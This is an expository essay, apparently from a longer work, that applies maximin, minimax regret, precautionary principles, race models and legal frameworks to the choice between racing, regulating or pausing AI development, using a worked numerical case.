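Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule in general, but he thought it made sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for environmental policy, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. In one of his examples, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B to $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds. Gardiner thinks climate change also meets the conditions, because the climate is too complex for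 reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable.

Harsanyi's example does not meet the conditions, since the passenger knows that a crash is very unlikely and cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi also claimed that maximin is reasonable only where it does about as well as expected utility. The worked case supports this claim if we change the values so that people care little about the gains. Suppose the present world is worth 98, slow success 99 and fast success 100. Racing then has an expected utility of 90, regulating 95 and pausing 97, so expected utility also favours pausing.

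Gardiner's rule can still be useful. With those values, pausing has higher expected utility than racing as long as the risk it would avoid is above about 2%, so someone who can't decide between 5% and 50% doesn't need to. If the risk might be one in a million, expected utility would favour racing, and only the requirement that the threat be realistic could make the two rules agree.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule doesn't capture people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better together, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

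### Whether AI meets the conditions

The lack of reliable probabilities seems the easiest condition to meet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, cite surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of more broadly catastrophic outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control. These are opinions about an event that has never happened. Still, Gardiner's rule doesn't apply to a person who says 10% and would bet on it, because she has a probability.

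Most people can hardly accept extinction. But the minimum that maximin secures must also be acceptable, and whether it is depends on who is choosing. A pause secures a good life for a healthy person of thirty, but it may leave someone with a terminal illness facing an early death.

The hardest condition to meet is that people care little for the gains. In Bostrom's model the gain is 1,400 years of life instead of 40. Jones's planner with a γ of 2 cares little for extra consumption, but would accept a large risk to halve mortality. Someone who thought a pause would be short could still meet the condition, because she would lose only the benefits of having AI sooner, but she would have to say how much the deaths during the pause matter to her.

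The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, by Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone might badly want a thousand years of healthy life and still think this about extinction. AI easily meets the condition on that reading, but so does every other activity with a credible chance of ending humanity, however small the chance and however useful the activity.

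The outcome then depends on which threats are credible. The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. He thinks a threat can be plausible because it fits with established science or resembles known cases, even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. Someone who accepts that standard can apply Gardiner's rule to AI without estimating the risk, but will also have to apply it to many other things.

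### Sunstein on deciding without probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown. He thinks the argument for maximin risks being trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Real policies rarely require so little sacrifice, and removing the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

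Sunstein rejects the familiar charge that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because the charge applies to people who know the odds and ignore them, as Harsanyi's passenger does, and here the odds are unknown. He also rejects the economist Milton Friedman's view that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event. People's choices do reveal something like probabilities, but so do the choices of Sunstein's two Labradors when they avoid cars and strangers, and making such choices doesn't give the dogs or Sunstein knowledge of the odds.

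He gives more weight to the objection that total ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%, and a range is sometimes enough to make a decision. In the worked case, someone choosing between the present world and a gamble on the best outcome should accept the gamble at any risk below 40%, so if she is sure the risk is between 1% and 30%, she doesn't need a more precise estimate. If she values catastrophe at −900, her limit is 4%, and she should reject the gamble if the range is 5% to 30%.

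When no range of probabilities settles the choice, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option leads to 10 or −5 and another to 15 or −6. Maximin favors the first. That makes sense if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the step from 10 to 15 is large. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad, though not catastrophic, and up to 90% likely. If it spends everything on the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the other hazards.

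Sunstein recommends maximin when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. He accepts that no rule settles the hardest cases. But when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even at the risk of taking too many precautions. He includes AI among his examples.

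His conclusion counts against racing, but it doesn't settle whether to regulate or pause, since binding rules can also provide strong protection. It also depends on excessive precautions doing less harm than insufficient ones. Many supporters of racing deny this, either because of the lives AI might save or because they expect somebody else to build it.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, takes lost benefits into account. The regret of a choice in a given state is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets in the worked case are as follows.

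| State of the world | Race | Regulate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is safe whatever people do | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 2. AI is safe only if people build it slowly | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 3. AI is safe only if people do not build it | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 4. Catastrophe comes whatever people do | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | 90 | 60 | 40 |

Pausing wins. State 4 causes no tie this time, because nobody can regret a choice that made no difference.

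Larger benefits can change the result, although they never could under maximin without state 4. If the two good AI outcomes rise by 100 points each, to 190 and 200, the largest regrets become 190 for racing, 60 for regulating and 140 for pausing, so regulating wins. If catastrophe is also worth −100 instead of 0, pausing wins again, with a largest regret of 140 against 160 for regulating.

But removing one policy can reverse the rule's ranking of the other two. With the larger benefits and catastrophe back at 0, pausing ranks above racing. If regulation turns out to be politically impossible, only those two policies remain. The largest regret is then 60 for racing and 140 for pausing, so racing ranks first, although neither policy has changed. Pausing ranked higher before only because racing would have caused great regret in state 2, where regulating would have succeeded. Under expected utility,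 removing an option never reverses the order of the others.

Supporters of precaution disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake is worth −12 and the chemical's side effects −5. If the chemical works, adding it prevents a loss of 12 but causes a loss of 5, so doing nothing has a regret of 7. If it is unnecessary or useless, adding it has a regret of 5. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it. Maximin favours doing nothing, because a dead lake with side effects is the worst outcome.

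Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it can recommend protective measures that might not work. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) counts both rules as forms of precaution.

Spending on AI safety costs money and may achieve nothing, so under maxmin expected utility Jones's planner would spend nothing on it. Under minimax regret she would spend something, because she would greatly regret saving the money if spending it could have prevented extinction.

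### If a rival will build anyway

All of these results assume that a pause stops AI from being built. Suppose instead that a rival country will build as fast as it can whatever the first country does.

| State of the world | Race | Regulate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is safe whatever people do | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 2. AI is safe only if people build it slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. AI is safe only if people do not build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
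| 4. Catastrophe comes whatever people do | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In state 1, a country that regulates or pauses gets some of the benefits but loses power to the rival. In states 2 and 3, the rival causes the catastrophe. Racing is now never worse than the other policies and is better in state 1. Its largest regret is 0, compared with 30 for regulating and 50 for pausing. The three policies tie under maximin, and both ways of breaking the tie favour racing. Racing also has the highest expected utility if the credence in state 1 is above zero. Assuming a worse catastrophe doesn't change this, because catastrophe is equally likely under all three policies.

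This reasoning is valid only if the rival's decision doesn't depend on the first country's. Jeffrey's businessman violated this condition when his purchase helped elect a bad mayor. Suppose there is some chance that the rival copies whichever policy the country adopts. If catastrophe is valued at −100, regulating beats racing only if that chance is above about 92%. If it is valued at −1,000, regulating beats racing when the chance is above about 32%, and pausing beats regulating when it is above about 86%. So the worse someone thinks extinction is, the less confident she has to be that the rival will follow for holding back to make sense.

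Two people who both judge policies by their worst outcomes can therefore prefer opposite policies, even if both put the risk from racing at 10%. The first thinks a pause would hold everywhere, so she compares extinction under racing with the present world under pausing, and prefers to pause. The second thinks a pause would leave a hostile government in permanent control of the world, which he considers worse than extinction, so he prefers to race. Even if he considered extinction the worst outcome, he would not expect a pause to make it less likely.

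It would help to ask them what they would do if each country could verify that the other had stopped. If the rival is his only reason for racing, he should then want to pause too. If she became certain that the rival would never stop, maximin would give her no reason to pause.

The evidence about rivals is thin. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Shortly afterwards, as Roussel and colleagues report, the American Enterprise Institute objected that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows what one large Chinese company intends to do when there is no agreement, but it is little evidence of what China's government would do if offered an agreement it could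 verify.

### A model in which the catastrophe cancels out

Tan reaches a result much like the rival table in his model of two countries racing to build AGI. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country, and I the cost of building. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

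The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 0.9, D is 1,000 and I is 9. A country will deploy if the prize exceeds 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 121. With a prize of 50, deploying first has an expected value of −64. Each country still deploys, because letting the rival go first has an expected value of −100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 10,000, the lower threshold stays at 10 and the upper one rises to 1,121, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

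Waiting offers no protection in Tan's race, whereas a country in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive if it doesn't attack, and the harm a war would do remains a reason for restraint.

Distrust makes the race worse. If a country thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance, it gains an extra reason to go first, worth D × (0.9 − 0.8), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The more such a country fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and might speed it up. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it go first, and that reason would also grow with D.

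Besides liability, Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the numerical example, a treaty would have to give the loser about 48% of the prize for the countries to wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses. Monitoring would calm the early stages of a race, but could cause a sprint at the end if a country saw that it was about to lose.

The cancellation depends on which options the model includes. A country can deploy first or let its rival deploy at the same level of risk, but neither country can ensure that nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which examines the choice before a race begins, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but he regards the race as already under way.

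### When self-interested states would hold back

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states chooses between racing and a moratorium. They assume, based on surveys of researchers, that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that wins under a moratorium causes none. Racing against a rival that holds back raises a state's chance of winning. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states.

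The policy a state prefers then depends on how large C is. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for two equally advanced states.

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Both hold back if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

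Between the two thresholds, each state wants to hold back if the other does and race if the other races. Two states with the same values and the same estimate of the risk could therefore end up in a race or a moratorium, depending only on what each expects the other to do. More technological uncertainty makes speed a less reliable way to win, so less fear of catastrophe is enough to make the states hold back.

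A gap between them creates a different problem, because the state behind has more to gain by cutting corners than the one safely ahead. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both held back, the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low and C is 2. The leader then prefers to hold back whatever its rival does, but the other state prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

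The preprint models a moratorium as building with maximum safety, after which one of the countries still wins superintelligence and gets the full prize. This is closer to regulating in a world where regulation always works than to the pause in the worked case. If AI is safe only when nobody builds it, as in state 3, holding back brings no prize, and the thresholds would have to change. The model also has the countries choose only once and omits the possibility that the loser later builds its own system.

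Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. They cite open letters, the AI safety institutes that governments have set up, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These show growing concern, but the model depends on how much worse a government considers a catastrophe than losing the race, which public polls don't measure. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which conducted the poll and advocates a ban.

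The two models differ most on what a state achieves by holding back alone. In Tan's, the risk of catastrophe stays the same because the rival deploys instead. In the other, when the states are equally advanced and uncertainty is low, a state that holds back while its rival races lowers the risk from 15% to about 12%, because it still has an 18% chance of winning safely. But its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, so holding back is worthwhile only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about nine times as bad as winning would be good.

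## The precautionary principle

When officials want to act against an unproven danger, they usually appeal to the precautionary principle, often shortened to "better safe than sorry", and rarely name maximin or minimax regret. Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded the possible danger because scientists had not yet proved that it caused lung disease, and much of the harm was done by the time they had.

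In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the principle notoriously difficult to define, despite the huge academic literature on it. One reason is that people use the name for rules with different purposes. Some rules limit the arguments a government may use, some assign the burden of proof, and some limit the options a government may choose.

### Excuses, burdens of proof and thresholds

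The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. A government that applied it to AI could not refuse to regulate merely because nobody has proved that AI could cause a catastrophe. But it could still race to develop AI if it thought the benefits were worth a 10% risk of catastrophe.

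The Rio version excludes the rule that Alexander attacked, on which a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it exists. Sunstein considers this version trivial, because he thinks everybody already accepts that a government can act without absolute proof. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many cases people had some evidence of harm and still used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation.

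In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and proposed a more demanding version. They held that whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof, meaning that the proposer must make a case before the default policy changes. This usually means proving safety to some agreed standard, though critics sometimes take it to mean that developers must prove absolute safety.

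Suppose the standard of proof is 95% confidence and racing has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Developers would fail to meet the standard if they had to show that racing is safe, and critics would fall much further short if they had to show that it is dangerous. Two people who agree on every probability and on the standard of proof can therefore support opposite policies because they disagree about who should have to meet it.

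The burden of proof also affects what people find out. Developers have a reason to study a product if they have to show that it is safe, but they may prefer not to study it if it counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. This matters for AI because the companies that build the systems have the best access to them.

Price applies similar reasoning to public debate. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price replied that wrongly dismissing an existential risk is so harmful that anyone who does so needs an extremely strong case, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to make one. His argument is about which risks deserve attention, so somebody could accept it and still oppose a pause.

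The version of the precautionary principle closest to a decision rule restricts which options can be chosen. As the philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated it, the decision-maker rules out any option that has a chance, however small, of leading to an outcome below some limit, then uses another rule to choose among the rest. A less extreme version rules out an option only if its probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. Gardiner's Rawlsian rule, by contrast, does not use probabilities.

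### Thresholds in the worked case

In the worked case, racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, regulating 4% and pausing 1%. The table below shows which policies meet each threshold.

| Highest risk allowed | Policies that pass | Highest expected utility among them |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Race, regulate, pause | Race (90) |
| 5% | Regulate, pause | Regulate (86.4) |
| 2% | Pause | Pause (59.4) |
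| 0.5% | None | None |

Peterson's filter needs adjusting because no policy has zero risk, as the last row shows. State 4 brings catastrophe whatever people do. One solution is to count only the risk that a policy adds, which is zero for pausing, 3 percentage points for regulating and 9 for racing.

A threshold affects the decision in much the same way as the risk attitudes in earlier sections. Someone with a 5% threshold regulates, as does someone who values catastrophe at −100 or has a risk exponent of 2. Someone with a 2% threshold pauses, as does someone who values catastrophe at −1,000. But a threshold is fixed beforehand, whereas the cutoff risk in Jones's or Bostrom's models depends on how good the benefits are. If the values of the two good AI outcomes rise to 190 and 200, the person with the 2% threshold still pauses, which scores 59.4, even though regulating would score 182.4.

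With a fixed limit, a small change in the evidence can also reverse the decision. Suppose new research moves 1.5 percentage points of probability from state 1 (AI is safe whatever people do) to state 3 (AI is safe only if nobody builds it). The risk from regulating rises from 4% to 5.5%, so a person with a 5% limit has to switch to pausing. Her expected utility falls from about 85 to 59, although she could hardly measure the change in probability.

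She also needs to decide whose estimate to compare with the threshold. On the pessimistic estimate from the section on ambiguity, racing carries a 50% risk, regulating 35% and pausing 2%, so only pausing passes a 5% threshold. On the optimistic estimate, all three pass. The threshold version therefore requires the probabilities whose absence led many people to the precautionary principle.

### Sunstein's paralysis objection

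Sunstein's best-known objection is to what he calls the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Every option carries some such risk, so the strong version rules out every option, including doing nothing. If AI development is paused, for example, people may die of diseases that AI could have cured, a reckless rival may build it first, and enforcing the pause may require dangerous amounts of surveillance. Max More's criticism of precaution also starts from the harm that restrictions can do.

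The usual reply is that hardly anyone defends a principle that any risk can trigger. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and of doing nothing are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. He found that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that most of the rules they did impose were limited and easy to reverse. One of these cases was a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

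This reply is weaker for AI than for saccharin, because a pause could do enormous harm. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) uses a definition of catastrophe that covers threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. If superintelligence would prevent most of the deaths that occur each year, which Bostrom puts at about 62 million, delaying it by a year would meet that definition. A precautionary principle that used this definition might rule out pausing as well as racing. One that applied only to extinction would usually allow a pause, but its supporters would have to explain why 62 million deaths a year should not trigger it.

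Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring a precautionary principle to be proportional, which involves two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test. To apply these tests, a government first sets a safety target, then looks for the weakest standard of evidence that would trigger action without also ruling out every available precaution.

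Suppose a government wants to prevent extinction and acts against any activity that scientists can plausibly link to it. Somebody may plausibly link a pause to extinction too, for example through a rival's rushed system. The government would then have to require stronger evidence until its rule allowed at least one policy. With a limit of 5% in the worked case, the rule allows both regulating and pausing, and regulating is the more efficient of the two.

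Experts disagree so strongly about AI that Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, doubts the evidence meets any suitable standard and concludes that the principle probably offers little help. But the Rio version was written for situations where experts disagree. Their disagreement is a better objection to versions that require a judgement about how large the risk is.

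### The price of precaution

Steel's tests do not settle how much safety to aim for. Efficiency means giving up as little as possible for a given level of safety, but people also need to know what level is worth the sacrifice. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, uses "the price of precaution" for everything people give up to be safer, including missed opportunities.

In the worked case, regulating instead of racing gives up 10 points in state 1, or 9 on average, and removes 6 percentage points of risk. That is 1.5 points given up for each percentage point removed. Moving from regulating to pausing gives up 30 points in states 1 and 2, or 28.8 on average, and removes only 3 more percentage points. That is 9.6 points for each percentage point, more than six times as much. A person who sets her threshold at 2% instead of 5% is accepting this higher rate, whether or not she has calculated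 it.

Munthe's main worry is that no sacrifice would seem too great to guard against an existential risk. If the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, studying the danger further always seems more important than any other use of the money. Each existential risk then becomes a black hole that could absorb all of humanity's resources. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion because even a tiny chance of escaping eternal torment outweighs any ordinary sacrifice.

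Häggström replies that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for competing religious teachings. Munthe answers that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that ignoring a danger because it is uncertain conflicts with the reason for worrying about existential risks at all. The comparison with Pascal's wager most weakens arguments about tiny probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% doesn't need Pascal's reasoning. If extinction has a finite value, as expected utility requires, there is a limit to what people should spend to prevent it, as in Jones's simulations.

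Munthe suggests two ways to limit precaution without expected utility. The first is to look for an option that is good enough and, once there is one, to treat further precaution as much harder to justify. In one of his examples, people already live to 300 and a technology with unclear risks might extend that to 400 or 500, so almost no extra risk seems worth taking. A treatment for a serious illness that has no existing therapy should be delayed much less. Munthe leaves open what counts as good enough, and a healthy person and a dying one would probably disagree about whether the present world is.

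His second suggestion, which is practical and which he finds slightly more promising, is to set end points in advance, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. People are more willing to start a demanding project if it has a concrete plan, and they find it hard to stop one unless they agreed beforehand on when it would end. A pause on AI with a fixed end date or a specific safety test for ending it would follow this advice and reduce the chance that a temporary pause became permanent.

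### Peterson's incoherence results

Peterson formulated the filter, but he is also one of the principle's main critics. In 2006 he argued that every serious formulation of the principle contradicts other conditions that a rational person should accept. Stewart has since proved more general versions of Peterson's two main results.

Consider a person who ranks options only by their probability of catastrophe, so that two options with the same probability are equally good. Suppose two plans for regulating AI each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe. Plan A leads to an outcome worth 90 in state 1 and 60 in state 2, and Plan B's values are reversed. State 1 is 15 times as probable as state 2, so Plan A is clearly better, but the person has to treat the plans as equal. She can avoid this by using expected utility to break ties, and Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might do so.

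The second result uses a weaker principle, which requires a person to reject an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe and neither risk is negligible. Peterson adds the condition that some improvement in the other outcomes could make up for some increase in the risk, and this conflicts with the principle. If "sufficiently more likely" means by 5 percentage points, the person has to choose regulating, with a 4% risk of catastrophe, over racing, with a 10% risk, even if successful racing were worth a million points. Anyone who thinks some benefit would be large enough to justify the extra risk has to give up the principle in that form.

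Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, objects that Peterson's condition assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary outcomes, which many supporters of precaution deny. Steel adds that any exact figure for the extra benefit needed to offset a higher chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary. Stewart shows that the conflict arises if there is even one pair of options in which choosing the much riskier one would be acceptable, so it doesn't depend on a precise offset or on comparing all outcomes.

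Stewart's result is hard to avoid, but it doesn't refute someone who believes that no benefit could ever justify a noticeably higher risk of extinction. She can hold the principle consistently as long as she doesn't also say that large enough benefits would change her mind. Neither result applies to the threshold rule in the worked case, because that rule allows trade-offs below the limit. With a 5% threshold, a person chooses regulating over pausing even though regulating is riskier.

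Stewart also explores reversing the order, so that people weigh trade-offs first and apply precaution afterwards. They keep every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one reasonable estimate, then choose among those with a more cautious rule. In the worked case, someone who accepts only the best guess keeps only racing, and so races. Someone who also accepts the pessimistic estimate keeps both racing and pausing, and pauses if their cautious rule is maxmin expected utility. So two people with the same best guess of 10% can choose opposite policies because one of them is less sure of it.

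### One release or twenty

Any threshold needs a scope, meaning the set of choices whose risks a person combines. Suppose a company plans 20 releases of increasingly capable AI, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the earlier ones have not. Each release is well below a 5% threshold. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so the series exceeds the threshold.

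In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) identifies this as a general problem. The risks that call for precaution typically build up over time, so a precautionary principle is effective only if it limits what people do over time. Even then, people may keep putting off the moment to stop, because the threshold is usually vague and one more step never seems to cross it. They may also ignore the risks they have already survived.

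Suppose the company plans only ten releases at a time. The risk from ten is 4.9%, which is within the limit. If nothing goes wrong, it plans another ten, which also carry a 4.9% risk, and so on. After 100 releases, the company has taken a total risk of 39% without breaking its rule.

It isn't obvious that the company is making a mistake, since past dangers can no longer hurt anyone, but some dangers from AI may not pass. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who applies Thoma's argument to AI, draws on a distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and risks that accumulate as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks gradually reduce their reserves without visible harm, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings the system down. If AI risks accumulate in this way, the tenth release remains dangerous after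 the eleventh.

Vredenburgh points out that the choice of scope can reverse the recommendation. A government that considers one release at a time will see a tiny risk and substantial benefits, such as better medical care and public services, so the principle will probably require it to go ahead. A government that considers the whole series of releases will probably have to be cautious. The principle doesn't settle which scope is right. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts they will choose a scope that leads to a ban.

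Some people hope that a serious accident will persuade the public to support a ban. Vredenburgh is sceptical, because a system with accumulating weaknesses may survive many shocks before it fails. She also objects that a regulator who deliberately allowed an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. She thinks governments should test the resilience of whole systems, as central banks do with stress tests.

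One response is to limit the total risk from a series of releases and divide that limit among them. A 5% limit over 20 releases allows each one a risk of about 0.26%. But a regulator would need to know how many releases there will be and apply the limit to all developers together. If five companies each kept within a separate 5% limit, the combined risk could be about 23%.

Expected utility largely avoids the problem. Suppose the 20 releases would raise the value of the world from 60 to 100 in equal steps. If catastrophe is worth 0, each release gains 2 points and risks at most half a point, and the whole series has an expected value of 90.5, compared with 60 for stopping. Both the individual releases and the series are therefore worthwhile. If catastrophe is worth −1,000, each release has a net expected loss of more than 3 points and the series has an expected value of about −5, so both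 are mistakes. In both cases the answer is the same whether people judge the releases one by one or together.

### Caution without a special rule

Expected utility also recommends more caution than its critics sometimes suppose. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people should give extra credit to a reversible option when the alternative is irreversible, the results are uncertain and they might learn more later. If people clear a rainforest, for example, they lose every other use they might have found for it. This argument doesn't assume that anyone is averse to risk.

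In the original table, pausing scores far below racing, but that pause never ends. Suppose instead that a short pause would reveal which state is true. People would then race in state 1, regulate in state 2 and leave the world as it is in state 3. The expected utility would be

0.90 × 100 + 0.06 × 90 + 0.03 × 60 = 97.2

minus the cost of the delay. Racing immediately scores 90, so a person should wait if the delay costs less than 7.2 points, even with catastrophe valued at only 0.

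Real tests would reveal less. Suppose a test gives a warning in half the cases where AI is in state 2 or 3, and never gives a false alarm. There is a 4.5% chance of a warning, after which people would avoid racing and expect an outcome worth 60, so the test is worth 0.045 × 60 = 2.7 points. In Anthropic's most pessimistic scenarios, AI might look safe until very late, so people might learn nothing by waiting.

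Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. People may die during a pause whom faster AI progress would have saved, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. The economists Chisholm and Clarke made the same point about climate policy, where delay adds greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. So the case for waiting depends on how much people would learn and which losses are reversible.

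The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a model along these lines in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns over time how dangerous a new technology is, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Their argument for regulation uses the same terms as the worked case and relies on ordinary economic assumptions.

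The economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change offers a different argument for caution, based on fat tails, which are probabilities that fall only slowly as outcomes get worse. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, the utility of a year, 7 − 1/c, can never exceed 7 but can fall without limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI halves everyone's consumption, a 0.5% chance that it cuts consumption to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it cuts it to an eighth, and so on. Each step is half as likely as the last but roughly twice as bad, so each adds between 0.01 and 0.02 to the expected loss of utility, and the total is infinite. If each step were a quarter as likely as the last, the total would be only about 0.027.

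When the tail is fat, the calculation depends almost entirely on disasters that nobody has observed. Any limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity. If people cannot be worse off than dead, for example, the most they can lose in a year is today's utility of 6. Extinction sets such a limit unless some futures are worse. The worked case has no fat tail for this reason, and Weitzman's argument adds most for people who fear a long and miserable future. The benefits of AI might also have a fat tail, but the ceiling on utility makes that matter much less for someone with a γ of 2.

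### Precaution in law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires every state to regulate the development of AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, not only a rule about the environment, so governments can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about the risk of extinction. They combine this with states' duty under human rights law to protect the right to life.

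They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content, so a government that didn't want to regulate could argue that the principle doesn't require it to. If all states accepted the duty, it would help with the problem of a rival that builds anyway, but if the rival ignored it, a country that complied would be in the same position as before.

European Union law goes further. The EU treaty mentions the principle only in connection with the environment, but in 2000 the European Commission said the principle applies much more widely in practice, wherever a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. A 2002 court decision confirmed that it is a general principle of European law. The treaty also requires a "high level of protection", and the European Environment Agency wants the public to have more say in what that means. In the worked case,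 that would give the public a say in setting the threshold.

Ethics Unwrapped describes the EU's AI Act and its AI Liability Directive as official applications of the principle, but the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive. The Act is a better example. It entered into force in August 2024, and it bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Its rules for high-risk systems resemble the Wingspread version, since a company will have to show that such a system meets certain requirements before selling it. But those rules were designed for uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Druzin and colleagues note that the Act requires a way to switch high-risk systems off safely but does not directly address the risk of extinction.

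American agencies start from the opposite default. A government guidance document, Circular A-4, explains how they should weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, so the burden falls on the people who want to regulate. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round a small, uncertain risk of disaster down to zero. He proposed amending the circular to cover catastrophic risks, but rejected the precautionary principle as the basis for this because he thinks it gives no definite answer when the risks are extreme, and because cost-benefit analysis is too well established to replace. Since numbers alone are unreliable when a tiny probability is multiplied by a vast loss, he wanted agencies to also explain their reasons in words.

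Cost-benefit analysis could still justify strict rules. At the $10 million value of a statistical life that Jones uses, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. It would be hard, though, to persuade officials that a rule had that effect. The Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to bring back the 2003 version. The circular covers only rules made by government agencies, so a company can train a new model without any such analysis.

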